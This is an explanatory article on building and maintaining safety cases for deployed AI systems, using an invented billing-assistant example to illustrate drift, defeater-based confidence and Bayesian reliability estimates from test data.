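# How Confidence in an AI Safety Argument Should Change After Deployment

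## What a safety argument claims, and what can change after release

A safety argument, which engineers more often call a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release an AI system. A reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then bases its decision partly on it. The tests behind the argument reflect the system, its users and its surroundings at the time of testing. All of these can change after release while the document stays the same, so someone has to work out how far the old tests still support the argument.

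*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such an argument into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The scope matters most after release because it is where the developer writes down the conditions that must stay true.

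### A billing assistant

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their bills. This example follows one in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026). The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, and it can recommend that a member of staff take over. It cannot change the account. A serious failure means giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, or telling a customer that a problem is solved when it is not.

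The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering billing questions from the company's household customers, in English, on the company's website. Four sub-claims support it. (They and their numbers are invented for the example.)

| Sub-claim | Evidence before release | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious failures occur in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. | 3,000 test conversations sampled from past support records, none with a serious failure | Customers will ask the same kinds of question, in the same proportions, as in the records |
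| 2. The assistant can read only the account of the customer who has logged in, and cannot alter it. | A review of its permissions, and attempts to reach other accounts through the billing database | The database and its access rules stay as they are |
| 3. People who set out to trick the assistant do not get private data out of it. | Two weeks of attacks by hired testers, none successful | Attackers know no technique that the testers lacked |
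| 4. The graders recognise a serious failure when they see one. | Billing experts graded 300 of the test conversations again and agreed with the first grades | The definition of a serious failure covers the harms that matter |

All four also assume that customers are talking to the version that the company tested.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. The argument itself is the reasoning that links evidence and claims, such as why 3,000 clean conversations support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and why four sub-claims are enough to support the top one. A reviewer might doubt the second step because none of the four sub-claims covers customers in debt, who could be hurt by correct but badly timed advice. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater.

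### Where the practice comes from

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had long meant following design rules for each product. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following rules made developers think about the safety of the whole system. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* names the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the privatisation of the railways among the events that pushed industries from prescribed processes towards arguments. New defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK now need a safety case before approval, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins). NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*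 (2020) also lists civil aviation, car makers and the US Food and Drug Administration as adopters.

The method is widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works. Most practitioners think it is effective, while critics say it can give a false sense of assurance.

AI developers began taking up safety cases in about 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.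 Part of the difficulty is that the older practice assumed a system that follows a specification. An aircraft control system does, and its safety argument largely settles until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it.

### Failure probability per demand

Sub-claim 1 contains a number, and somebody has to say what the number counts. Software reliability engineers start from the demand, one unit of use on which the system can succeed or fail. For the assistant, a demand is one conversation. Zhao has it begin with a new request and end with an answer, a hand-over to staff, the customer giving up, or a limit on the number of turns. The operational profile lists the kinds of demand that occur in use and how often each occurs. The failure probability per demand is then the chance that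 the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile:

$$p = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible demand, $P(x)$ is that demand's share of use, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. A language model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so for the assistant it is better to treat $F(x)$ as the chance of failure on $x$. The format of a prompt also matters. In an experiment Zhao cites, changing the format without changing the meaning shifted the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

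Assessors can't list every possible conversation, so they work with groups of conversations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that the same sum holds over groups of inputs, with each group's share of use multiplied by its failure rate and the results added together. Suppose the assistant's true failure rates are those in the table below, and that after a price rise many more customers write in to dispute a charge.

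| Kind of conversation | Serious failures per 10,000 of this kind | Number in 10,000 at release | Expected failures | Number in 10,000 after the price rise | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a charge | 1 | 7,000 | 0.7 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Payment dates and methods | 2 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Disputing a charge | 40 | 500 | 2.0 | 2,500 | 10.0 |
| All | | 10,000 | 3.2 | 10,000 | 11.0 |

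At release, the assistant fails seriously in 3.2 of every 10,000 conversations, below the limit of 10. After the price rise, it fails in 11, so sub-claim 1 is false even though nobody has changed the assistant. The release tests would have given little warning. In the old mix, 3,000 conversations include about 150 disputes, and at the assistant's failure rate on disputes, there is a 55% chance that it handles all 150 without a serious failure.

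Real models show similar gaps between kinds of task. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of tasks. Those mixes were illustrative rather than measured in actual use.

A low average failure rate does not cover attackers, who choose what to type in response to the defences they meet. Their conversations need not follow any profile of ordinary use, so Zhao asks for separate safety and security arguments, and sub-claim 3 has its own evidence. A broader objection is that, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent that may meet arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions has no fixed distribution of demands over which to compute a failure rate.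 This seems right for general-purpose agents, and a failure rate quoted for one deserves suspicion. The objection is weaker for a billing assistant, whose owner has years of records of what customers ask. If the share of each kind of request is uncertain, the owner can calculate the failure rate for a range of plausible profiles.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is any change after release in users, conditions of use, the system or outside knowledge that makes earlier evidence less relevant. Habli lists seven things a safety argument typically depends on, including the system's design, its environment, the list of hazards and the estimated risk of each, and notes that all of them can change and often do. Distinguishing the kinds of drift is useful because they weaken different evidence and a company discovers them in different ways.

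The price rise changed who uses the assistant and what they use it for. The same happens if the company opens the assistant to small businesses, or if customers discover that it will draft complaint letters. These changes weaken the evidence for sub-claim 1 most, but they don't weaken the review of permissions.

The assistant's surroundings can also change. Staff might rewrite the policy documents. An update to the billing database might change the format of the amounts it returns, or it might widen an access rule and so undercut sub-claim 2. For agents that operate ordinary software on a user's behalf, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists redesigned interfaces, new permission prompts, altered connections to tools and reordered workflows as changes that quickly make an evaluation's assumptions out of date.

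The system itself can also change. Besides the model, Zhao counts the standing instructions, the settings for generating text, the component that retrieves documents, the filters, and the routing of requests as part of the system. A change to any of these produces a system that the tests did not quite cover, and the company may not be the one that made the change. Many applications run on a model that another firm maintains, and Lee and colleagues observe that the firm may update it without notice. The boundary between the system and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Zhao includes the retrieval component, but the policy documents could reasonably be treated as part of the surroundings. The choice has to be recorded in the argument, or nobody will be responsible for dealing with changes to the documents.

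Outside knowledge can change while the assistant and its customers stay the same. Researchers may publish a new way to trick language models, or a better test may trigger a failure that the old tests could not trigger. Sub-claim 3 may then turn out to have been false since release. To prepare for such discoveries, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software that people build around a model. It requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance. Better knowledge can also change the grading. If the company adopts a stricter definition of serious failure, the measured rate will rise even if the service has not changed, so Zhao recommends versioning the grading rules separately from the system.

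### What age does to a test result

The passage of time is not on this list. In *Software Aging*, a 1994 lecture, Parnas imagines a critic who protests, "If a program is correct today, it will be correct 100 years from now." Parnas agrees but thinks this is beside the point. Software ages because its owners fail to adapt it to new needs, or because the changes they make damage it. The first product Parnas built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it.

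The same applies to test results. Suppose that in March the company tested version 1 on 3,000 conversations, in the mix customers were having at the time, and found no serious failure. That finding will remain true, but it can become weaker evidence about the conversations customers are having now.

The step can weaken when the test result becomes less relevant. The company knows that disputes have risen from 5% to 25% of conversations, so a result based mostly on simple questions is weaker evidence about present use. The company can measure that shift and test more disputes.

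The other way is to lose assurance that nothing has changed. The company knows of no change, but it may not have looked. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) describes the problem for AI tools that inspect code. Assurance of a conventional tool can stand until its program, rules, scope or environment changes. With a language model, the provider can replace the model without changing its name, and the tool will go on returning findings. The longer a company goes without checking, the more likely it is to have missed such a replacement, so here elapsed time does matter, as a proxy for changes that nobody looked for. A company that runs a fixed copy of the model on its own servers, and verifies every day that the files are identical, has very little of this doubt about the model, however old the test is, though it may still have plenty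 of doubt about whether its customers have changed.

Lowering confidence in a test at a fixed rate as it ages would therefore be a mistake. It would leave too little confidence in a year-old test of an unchanged assistant with a stable customer base, and too much in last week's test if the supplier replaced the model yesterday.

### From arguments written once to arguments maintained through life

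Long before language models existed, safety engineers knew that safety arguments go out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a requirement that engineers examine any amendment to a system's deployment against the assumptions and objectives in its safety case, but the standards offered little advice on how to do this. Requirements, argument and evidence depend on one another, so one change can force several more, and poorly structured documents make it hard to see which ones. Practice also departs from written procedures without anyone deciding that it should. Habli shows pages from a Boeing 757 reference handbook both as printed and with annotations that pilots had added.

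In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the traditional view that engineers should not have to update safety arguments often, and that an argument that needs updating after the system enters operation was invalid to begin with. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had already introduced an alternative, the dynamic safety case, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. Habli describes its aim as computing confidence continuously from operational data and revising the reasoning before problems occur. Engineers first identify the sources of doubt in the argument and link each to something they can measure. They then monitor those quantities, analyse how the readings affect confidence in the related claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

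AI developers have so far adopted the safety case more than the practice of maintaining it throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a release, whereas in safety engineering a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. They acknowledge that some AI proposals include monitoring after deployment.

Engineers can write part of the response in advance as rules. In one of Habli's examples, a rule removes the parts of the argument that relied on an assumption about air traffic density once traffic is denser than assumed. In another, an engineer receives an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. The billing assistant's owner could write a similar rule using a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold tied to one claim. If disputes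 exceeded 10% of conversations in any week, the 3,000 test conversations would no longer count as sufficient support for sub-claim 1 until the company had tested more disputes.

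## Listing the doubts an argument has answered, and reopening them

A rule that sets aside old tests once disputes pass 10% of conversations works only if somebody has written down what those tests were meant to settle. One way to keep that record is to list the reasons for doubting the safety argument, note what answered each one, and cross out an answer when a change makes it irrelevant. This method is based on eliminative induction, the view that confidence in a claim grows as people find and remove reasons to doubt it, and that more favourable cases add nothing unless they remove a doubt.

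In 1620 Francis Bacon derided induction that merely lists positive instances. He wanted investigators to vary the circumstances instead, but never worked out the details. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen did, notably in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, retells Cohen's main example, an experiment on whether bees can tell colours apart. Karl von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and found that bees came back to it. They might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those too.

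Cohen imagines a list of $n$ tests for claims of a given type. The first test varies the circumstance most likely to overturn such a claim, and each later test repeats all the earlier variations and adds one more. A claim that passes every test through test $i$ has a support grade of $i|n$, which later writers call its Baconian probability. Repeating test $i$ may expose a mistake and lower the grade, but it can't raise the grade to $i+1$ because it doesn't test the claim in any new circumstances.

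The same holds for claims about rates. If the billing company grades 30,000 household conversations instead of 3,000, it will know the failure rate for households more precisely but learn nothing about the rate for small businesses.

Safety engineers later adapted the scheme. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein replaced Cohen's ordered experiments with a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubting an argument. If engineers have identified $n$ defeaters and eliminated $i$ of them, confidence is $i|n$, which they read as "i out of n" and not as a fraction. A score of $n|n$ means that no identified doubt remains, not that the claim is certain. On this view, a successful test raises confidence only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

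Starting from doubts is partly a defence against wishful thinking. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The software company BlackBerry QNX turned to eliminative induction for a certification in 2018, according to its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. It asked its engineers to argue that their system was unsafe and then try to eliminate their own objections.

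### Doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack, and illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as Tweety really being a bat. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, by describing circumstances in which the evidence could be sound and the conclusion still doubtful. For example, Tweety could be a chick of a species that flies, and so a bird that can't fly yet.

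Their more serious example is a keypad on a medical device. The claim that its markings are unambiguous rests on a design review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no user errors. They raise six doubts. The review might have covered an old design, or the reviewers might have done a poor job. The logs might be inaccurate, there might have been too few trials, the users might have been atypical, or the conditions of use might have been atypical. The first four doubts have answers. The last two, which a release is most likely to confirm, have none, so confidence is 4|6.

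Authors use these terms differently. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "undercutting" for any case where the evidence is too weak for the claim, including flaws that Goodenough and colleagues would call undermining. Recording what each doubt challenges is safer than relying on the label.

### Sixteen doubts about the billing assistant

Suppose the billing company's reviewers identify 16 doubts before release and answer 14 of them. Six months later, the company opens the assistant to small businesses, whose accounts sit in the same database under the same access rules. The table follows each doubt through that change. (The doubts and answers are invented.)

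| | Doubt | Aimed at | At release | After small businesses join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test conversations are unlike the ones customers have | Inference | Answered: sampled from the past year's records | Reopened |
| 2 | 3,000 conversations are too few for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Inference | Answered: at that failure rate, a clean run this long has only a 5% chance | Answered |
| 3 | The company tested a different version from the one it released | Evidence | Answered: the version records match | Answered |
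| 4 | Staff recorded past conversations inaccurately | Evidence | Answered: the records are full transcripts | Answered |
| 5 | The policy documents contain wrong household prices | Claim | Answered: billing staff checked every price | Answered |
| 6 | A customer can open another customer's account | Claim | Answered: every attempt failed | Answered |
| 7 | The reviewers saw an old list of permissions | Evidence | Answered: they copied it from the live system | Answered |
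| 8 | Account data can leak by a route other than the billing database | Inference | Answered: no other connection reaches it | Answered |
| 9 | An attack succeeded and the testers missed it | Evidence | Answered: a search of the logs found none | Answered |
| 10 | Real attackers will persist for longer than two weeks | Inference | Answered: one household's data is not worth the effort | Reopened |
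| 11 | Attackers know a technique that the testers lacked | Inference | Open | Open |
| 12 | The experts who checked the grades don't know these bills well | Evidence | Answered: all of them work on household bills | Reopened |
| 13 | The experts saw the first grades before giving their own | Evidence | Answered: they graded blind | Answered |
| 14 | The definition of a serious failure omits a harm that matters | Inference | Answered: it covers every harm in two years of complaints | Reopened |
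| 15 | Staff fail to take over when the assistant asks them to | Inference | Answered: staff took every hand-over in a trial | Answered |
| 16 | Correct advice at a bad moment hurts customers in debt | Inference | Open | Open |
| 17 | Businesses have negotiated prices that the policy documents omit | Claim | | New |
| 18 | An employee can see details meant only for the business's owner | Claim | | New |

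Confidence at release is 14|16. The change reopens doubts 1, 10, 12 and 14, which lowers it to 10|16, and adds two new doubts, which makes it 10|18. Confidence falls in jumps on the day of the change, and the company can trace each jump to a line in the table. The four doubts are reopened because the company noticed that its answers to them were about households, not because it discovered that the assistant treats businesses badly.

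Each reopened doubt needs its own answer. Ten thousand more clean household conversations would answer none of the eight open doubts. Three thousand clean business conversations could answer doubt 1, but only after the company has found graders who understand business bills well enough to tell whether the conversations were clean. Those conversations would not answer doubt 10, which requires testers who attack business accounts as persistently as people attracted by business data might. The company could also withdraw the assistant from small businesses. The four old answers would then apply again, provided nothing else had changed, and confidence would return to 14|16.

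The test results depend on the graders in a way David Schum described when he extended Cohen's ideas to witnesses in court. To conclude from a witness's report that an event happened, a court has to accept that the witness is honest, that the witness's belief follows from what they sensed, and that their senses were accurate. Doubts left unanswered at one stage carry over to the next. Likewise, every open doubt about the graders is also a doubt about sub-claim 1, even though the company listed those doubts under sub-claim 4.

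Counter-evidence can reopen a doubt, as a change of use can. Diemert and colleagues allow for such evidence, giving the example of a field-trial report of a particular misbehaviour. If a customer were shown a neighbour's bill, that confirmed failure would reopen doubt 6, however many earlier attempts to produce one had been unsuccessful.

### What the count leaves out

Graydon objects that scores like 14|16 rely on counting, which Cohen never intended. Cohen's grades are ranks, like places in a race. They show which of two similar claims has better support, but not by how much. Cohen considered counting the trials a claim had passed and rejected the idea, partly because one circumstance can matter more than several others combined. For claims about birds' plumage, for example, whether the birds are mating is probably more relevant than the temperature.

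Doubts about a safety argument differ in importance. Graydon compares the possibility that engineers tested the wrong version of the software with the possibility that random memory errors corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. Both are defeaters, and each, once answered, adds one to a count of answered doubts. If that count falls by four, the loss could be trivial or disastrous, depending on which four answers no longer hold.

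The count also depends on how finely reviewers divide the doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) themselves give an example, in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, in which the same claim and evidence score 1|2 or 3|4. In the billing example, suppose the reviewers split doubt 1 into ten doubts, one for each kind of question. The score would be 23|25 at release and 10|27 after small businesses joined. Splitting the doubt would make the company appear to have lost thirteen answers instead of four, without changing the assistant or its customers.

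This score can also make a more thorough review look worse. A rival company that thought of five doubts and answered them all would score 5|5, which looks better than 14|16, but its reviewers may just have stopped looking. Graydon warns that one argument can score better than another even when its support is weaker.

Goodenough and colleagues answer some of these objections. They had already cautioned in 2012 that such scores cannot be compared directly. They advise readers to ignore the total and look at the residual doubts, meaning those still open. They also argue that a sensible developer wouldn't pad a list with trivial doubts, just as they wouldn't fill a safety case with very unlikely hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently, and that nobody has shown doubts to be similar enough in importance for the differences not to matter.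 Graydon would rename the measure and have its users say plainly that it lacks empirical validation.

Graydon is right about comparisons between arguments, and a regulator should not set a pass mark such as 15|18. The objections are much weaker when a company compares a list with its own earlier version. After small businesses joined, four answered doubts reopened and no open ones were answered, so the argument has less support however the doubts are weighted. If the company then answers doubt 1 while a new attack technique reopens doubt 9, the score stays the same, and somebody has to judge which doubt matters more.

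Keeping one list over time also makes the penalty for diligence less of a problem. Doubts 17 and 18 came with the new customers. If a reviewer who looks harder instead notices a doubt that applied all along, the company can restate its release score as 14|17. Later readers can then see that the argument was always weaker than it looked, and won't attribute the lower score to a change after release.

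Instead of counting, Diemert and colleagues grade the answer to each doubt as giving low, moderate or high confidence, and write down in advance which evidence justifies each grade. For a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has no defect, and adding a formal proof raises this to high. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) develops the approach into a language called Certus. Engineers use it to attach phrases such as "very high belief" to claims, and to make those phrases depend on whether evidence is available and on the readings of performance indicators, which suits an argument that has to change after release. The grades still rest on engineers' judgement, but a reader can see and dispute the reason for each one.

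### Combining support, doubts and accepted risks

A list of answered doubts doesn't show how good the answers are. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, also asks engineers to build each step of the supporting argument so that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. For the billing assistant, that would require an extra claim that the four sub-claims cover every serious danger, and doubt 16 shows that the company can't yet support it. Until it can, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the company insert a placeholder to keep the gap visible.

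They also ask whether each piece of evidence can tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure that they use compares two probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits equally well whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. In their example, engineers used a previous version of a system to validate a procedure for judging test results. If the requirements have since changed, that validation is not evidence of how the procedure handles the changed ones, so its weight for them is zero.

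The grading of the billing assistant has the same weakness. Billing experts agreed with the first grades on 300 household conversations. Suppose this agreement had a 90% chance if the graders can recognise a serious failure in household conversations, and a 30% chance if they can't. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. For the claim that the graders can recognise a serious failure in business conversations, the measure is close to zero, because the experts would have been about as likely to agree on the household conversations whether or not that claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of low, medium and high to invented probabilities like these, but the comparison shows why the old answer to doubt 12 doesn't cover business conversations.

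Their standard for a finished argument is indefeasibility, which means that engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts are allowed if somebody has examined and accepted each one. The billing argument might have met the standard at release with 14|16, if the board had examined doubts 11 and 16 and accepted them for stated reasons. It fails once small businesses join, because six doubts are then open and nobody has decided whether to accept them. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats logical soundness, probability, the search for defeaters and residual risk as four separate views of one argument. For systems that contain machine-learned parts, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates to go with the method. One template covers changes over a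 system's life and includes a table of typical defeaters.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier model is too weak to add to the risk of cyberattacks. They examined a fragment with only seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in its conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 50 such components would need 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be very hard to reach where a component depends on judgements about the future, such as what attackers will manage to do. They conclude that it is an open question whether anyone can reach the much higher confidence that catastrophic harms would call for.

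The seven components were independent and every one was necessary, so doubt about any of them lowered confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues note that several different lines of argument for the same claim might do better. They still recommend the method because looking for doubts improves a safety case even when the final number is not credible, and they want people from outside the company to help look. Since no team can investigate every doubt at once, they propose ranking doubts by how much each could reduce confidence or break the logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to settle. The billing company could use the same ranking to decide which of its eight open doubts to tackle first.

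### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, nearly half of them with experience in the car industry. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had applied a numerical method to a real system. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so these shares are a poor guide to the industry. Still, the interviewees clearly preferred review and argument to calculation.

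One participant said that a team that had already written safety cases for several releases tried doubting them and found about 25 problems nobody had seen before. About a dozen had no easy fix. This is a single account from someone who likes the method, though it is the kind of result the method is meant to produce.

People who used defeaters complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for more. Some wanted to keep answered doubts in the document as a record of the work, while others feared that readers unused to the style would take them for admissions of weakness. Keeping them seems clearly better for an argument that has to hold up after release, because a company can't reopen a doubt it has deleted.

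People also disagree about whether answering a doubt should make us more confident in an argument than we were before anyone raised it. One view is that the answer only restores the earlier level of confidence. Another is that the argument deserves more confidence because it has survived a challenge. Someone who holds the first view will care only about the two open doubts in 14|16, while someone who holds the second will also count the fourteen answers in the argument's favor.

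Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. They doubted that the methods worked, found the results hard to interpret, and expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too.

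## Putting a number on confidence before release

That objection is weakest when the claim is about a rate, like sub-claim 1's limit of 1 serious failure in 1,000 conversations, because a company can run tests and count failures. Statisticians have two ways to get a 95% figure from the billing company's 3,000 clean conversations, and only one gives the probability that the claim is true.

### Testing without a failure

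Suppose the assistant's failure probability per demand is 1 in 1,000, and the company draws its test conversations at random from the operational profile. Each conversation has a 0.999 chance of passing, so $n$ in a row all pass with probability $0.999^n$. That probability drops below 5% at 2,995 conversations, and a worse assistant would have a smaller chance of passing them all. After 2,995 clean conversations, the company can therefore claim with 95% classical confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Stricter limits need proportionally more tests, so a limit of 1 in a million takes about three million clean conversations.

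The 95% describes how hard it is to pass the test by luck. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

Classical confidence can differ greatly from the probability that an assistant meets the limit. Suppose 1,000 companies each run the 3,000-conversation test. At 950 of them, the assistant fails slightly more often than the limit of once in 1,000 conversations. At the other 50, it fails once in 10,000. About 47 of the bad assistants pass by luck, along with about 37 of the good ones. More than half of the assistants that pass therefore break the limit, even though each passed with 95% classical confidence.

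### Why the starting belief is hard to defend

To get a Bayesian probability, an assessor has to start from a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. If the assistant then fails $r$ times in $n$ conversations, the updated curve is another Beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\;\rightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+r,\;b+n-r)$$

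The posterior's expected failure rate is $(a+r)/(a+b+n)$, so the prior carries the same weight as $a+b$ imaginary conversations, $a of which are failures. Setting $a=b=1$ makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before testing. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 95.0%. With one failure among the 3,000, that probability is 80.1%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses this "textbook" model as a baseline and notes that any such result holds only for one definition of failure and one way of scoring answers.

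The arithmetic is easy, but the curve is hard to justify. Setting $a=b=1$ means believing, before the test, that the assistant has a 50% chance of failing seriously in more than half of its conversations. Nobody about to release it believes that. An assessor could instead choose a curve to match a real belief, such as being 80% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Beta(1, 16,094) fits that belief, but it also implies a 99.99999% probability, before any testing, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor never claimed to be that sure, and the near-certainty comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

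Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that such curves are safe only when there are plenty of failures, because the data then outweigh the prior. Their underwater robots have too few catastrophic failures for that. For more common events, they use a range of priors instead of one, which shows when the data contradict the assessor.

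Suppose the billing company expects the assistant to hand over 5% to 10% of conversations to staff, and gives that belief as much weight as 100 to 1,000 observed conversations. If it then observes a rate of 7% in 1,000 conversations, the range narrows to between 6% and 8.5%. If it observes 20% instead, the range becomes 12.5% to 19.1%, which is wider than before the test.

### The worst case consistent with one belief

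Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the curve. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that belief could produce. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and has no further opinion. The claim is still that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

The 80% could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10,000. The least favourable place is 1 in 10,000 itself, because a good assistant with that rate is the least likely to get through the test cleanly, so a clean test supports it least. The other 20% could lie anywhere above 1 in 10,000. Anything up to 1 in 1,000 would count in favour of the claim, so the worst case puts all of it higher. It belongs only just above 1 in 1,000, because among the assistants that break the limit, those are the likeliest to pass by luck. After $n$ clean conversations,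 confidence in the claim is therefore at least

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.9999)^n}{0.8\,(0.9999)^n+0.2\,(0.999)^n}$$

The assessor's probability that the claim is true comes to 0.80 before the test, 0.908 after 1,000 clean conversations and 0.984 after 3,000. The odds, which are this probability divided by the probability that the claim is false, start at 4 to 1. Every 1,000 clean conversations multiply the odds by about 2.5, so they reach roughly 60 to 1 after 3,000.

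The result depends heavily on how sure the assessor was to begin with:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The two values are the least favourable interpretation of what the assessor was willing to say, and using them doesn't require believing that the true rate equals one or the other. In the earlier example, the assistant's true rate at release was 3.2 in 10,000, which lies between them. Under this interpretation, no amount of clean testing will support a limit below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate was lower.

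Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% classical confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company needs 275 million miles without a death. Under the conservative method, it needs 69 million if it is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers, and 476 million if it is only 10% sure.

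A strong prior can replace about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs strong evidence behind it. The researchers suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and asking what share of them proved as good as hoped over long use. They also point to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A company releasing a language model has much less history of this kind, so 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to defend. The evidence for the 80% must also be separate from the 3,000 test conversations, or the company will count those conversations twice.

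A worst-case prior is the worst case for only one question. Suppose the company wants the expected failure rate after 3,000 clean conversations instead of the probability that the limit holds. The two points above give a rate of about 1.15 in 10,000, but the true worst case for this question places the 20% near 4.6 in 10,000 and gives a rate of about 1.28 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior in this way always errs towards optimism.

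### What one failure costs

Suppose one of the 3,000 conversations was a serious failure. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations is ten times as likely to produce that failure as one that fails once in 10,000, so in the two-point model the failure divides the odds by ten. The odds drop from about 60:1 to about 6:1, and confidence drops from 0.984 to 0.856. The company would need about 2,560 more clean conversations to get back to 0.984.

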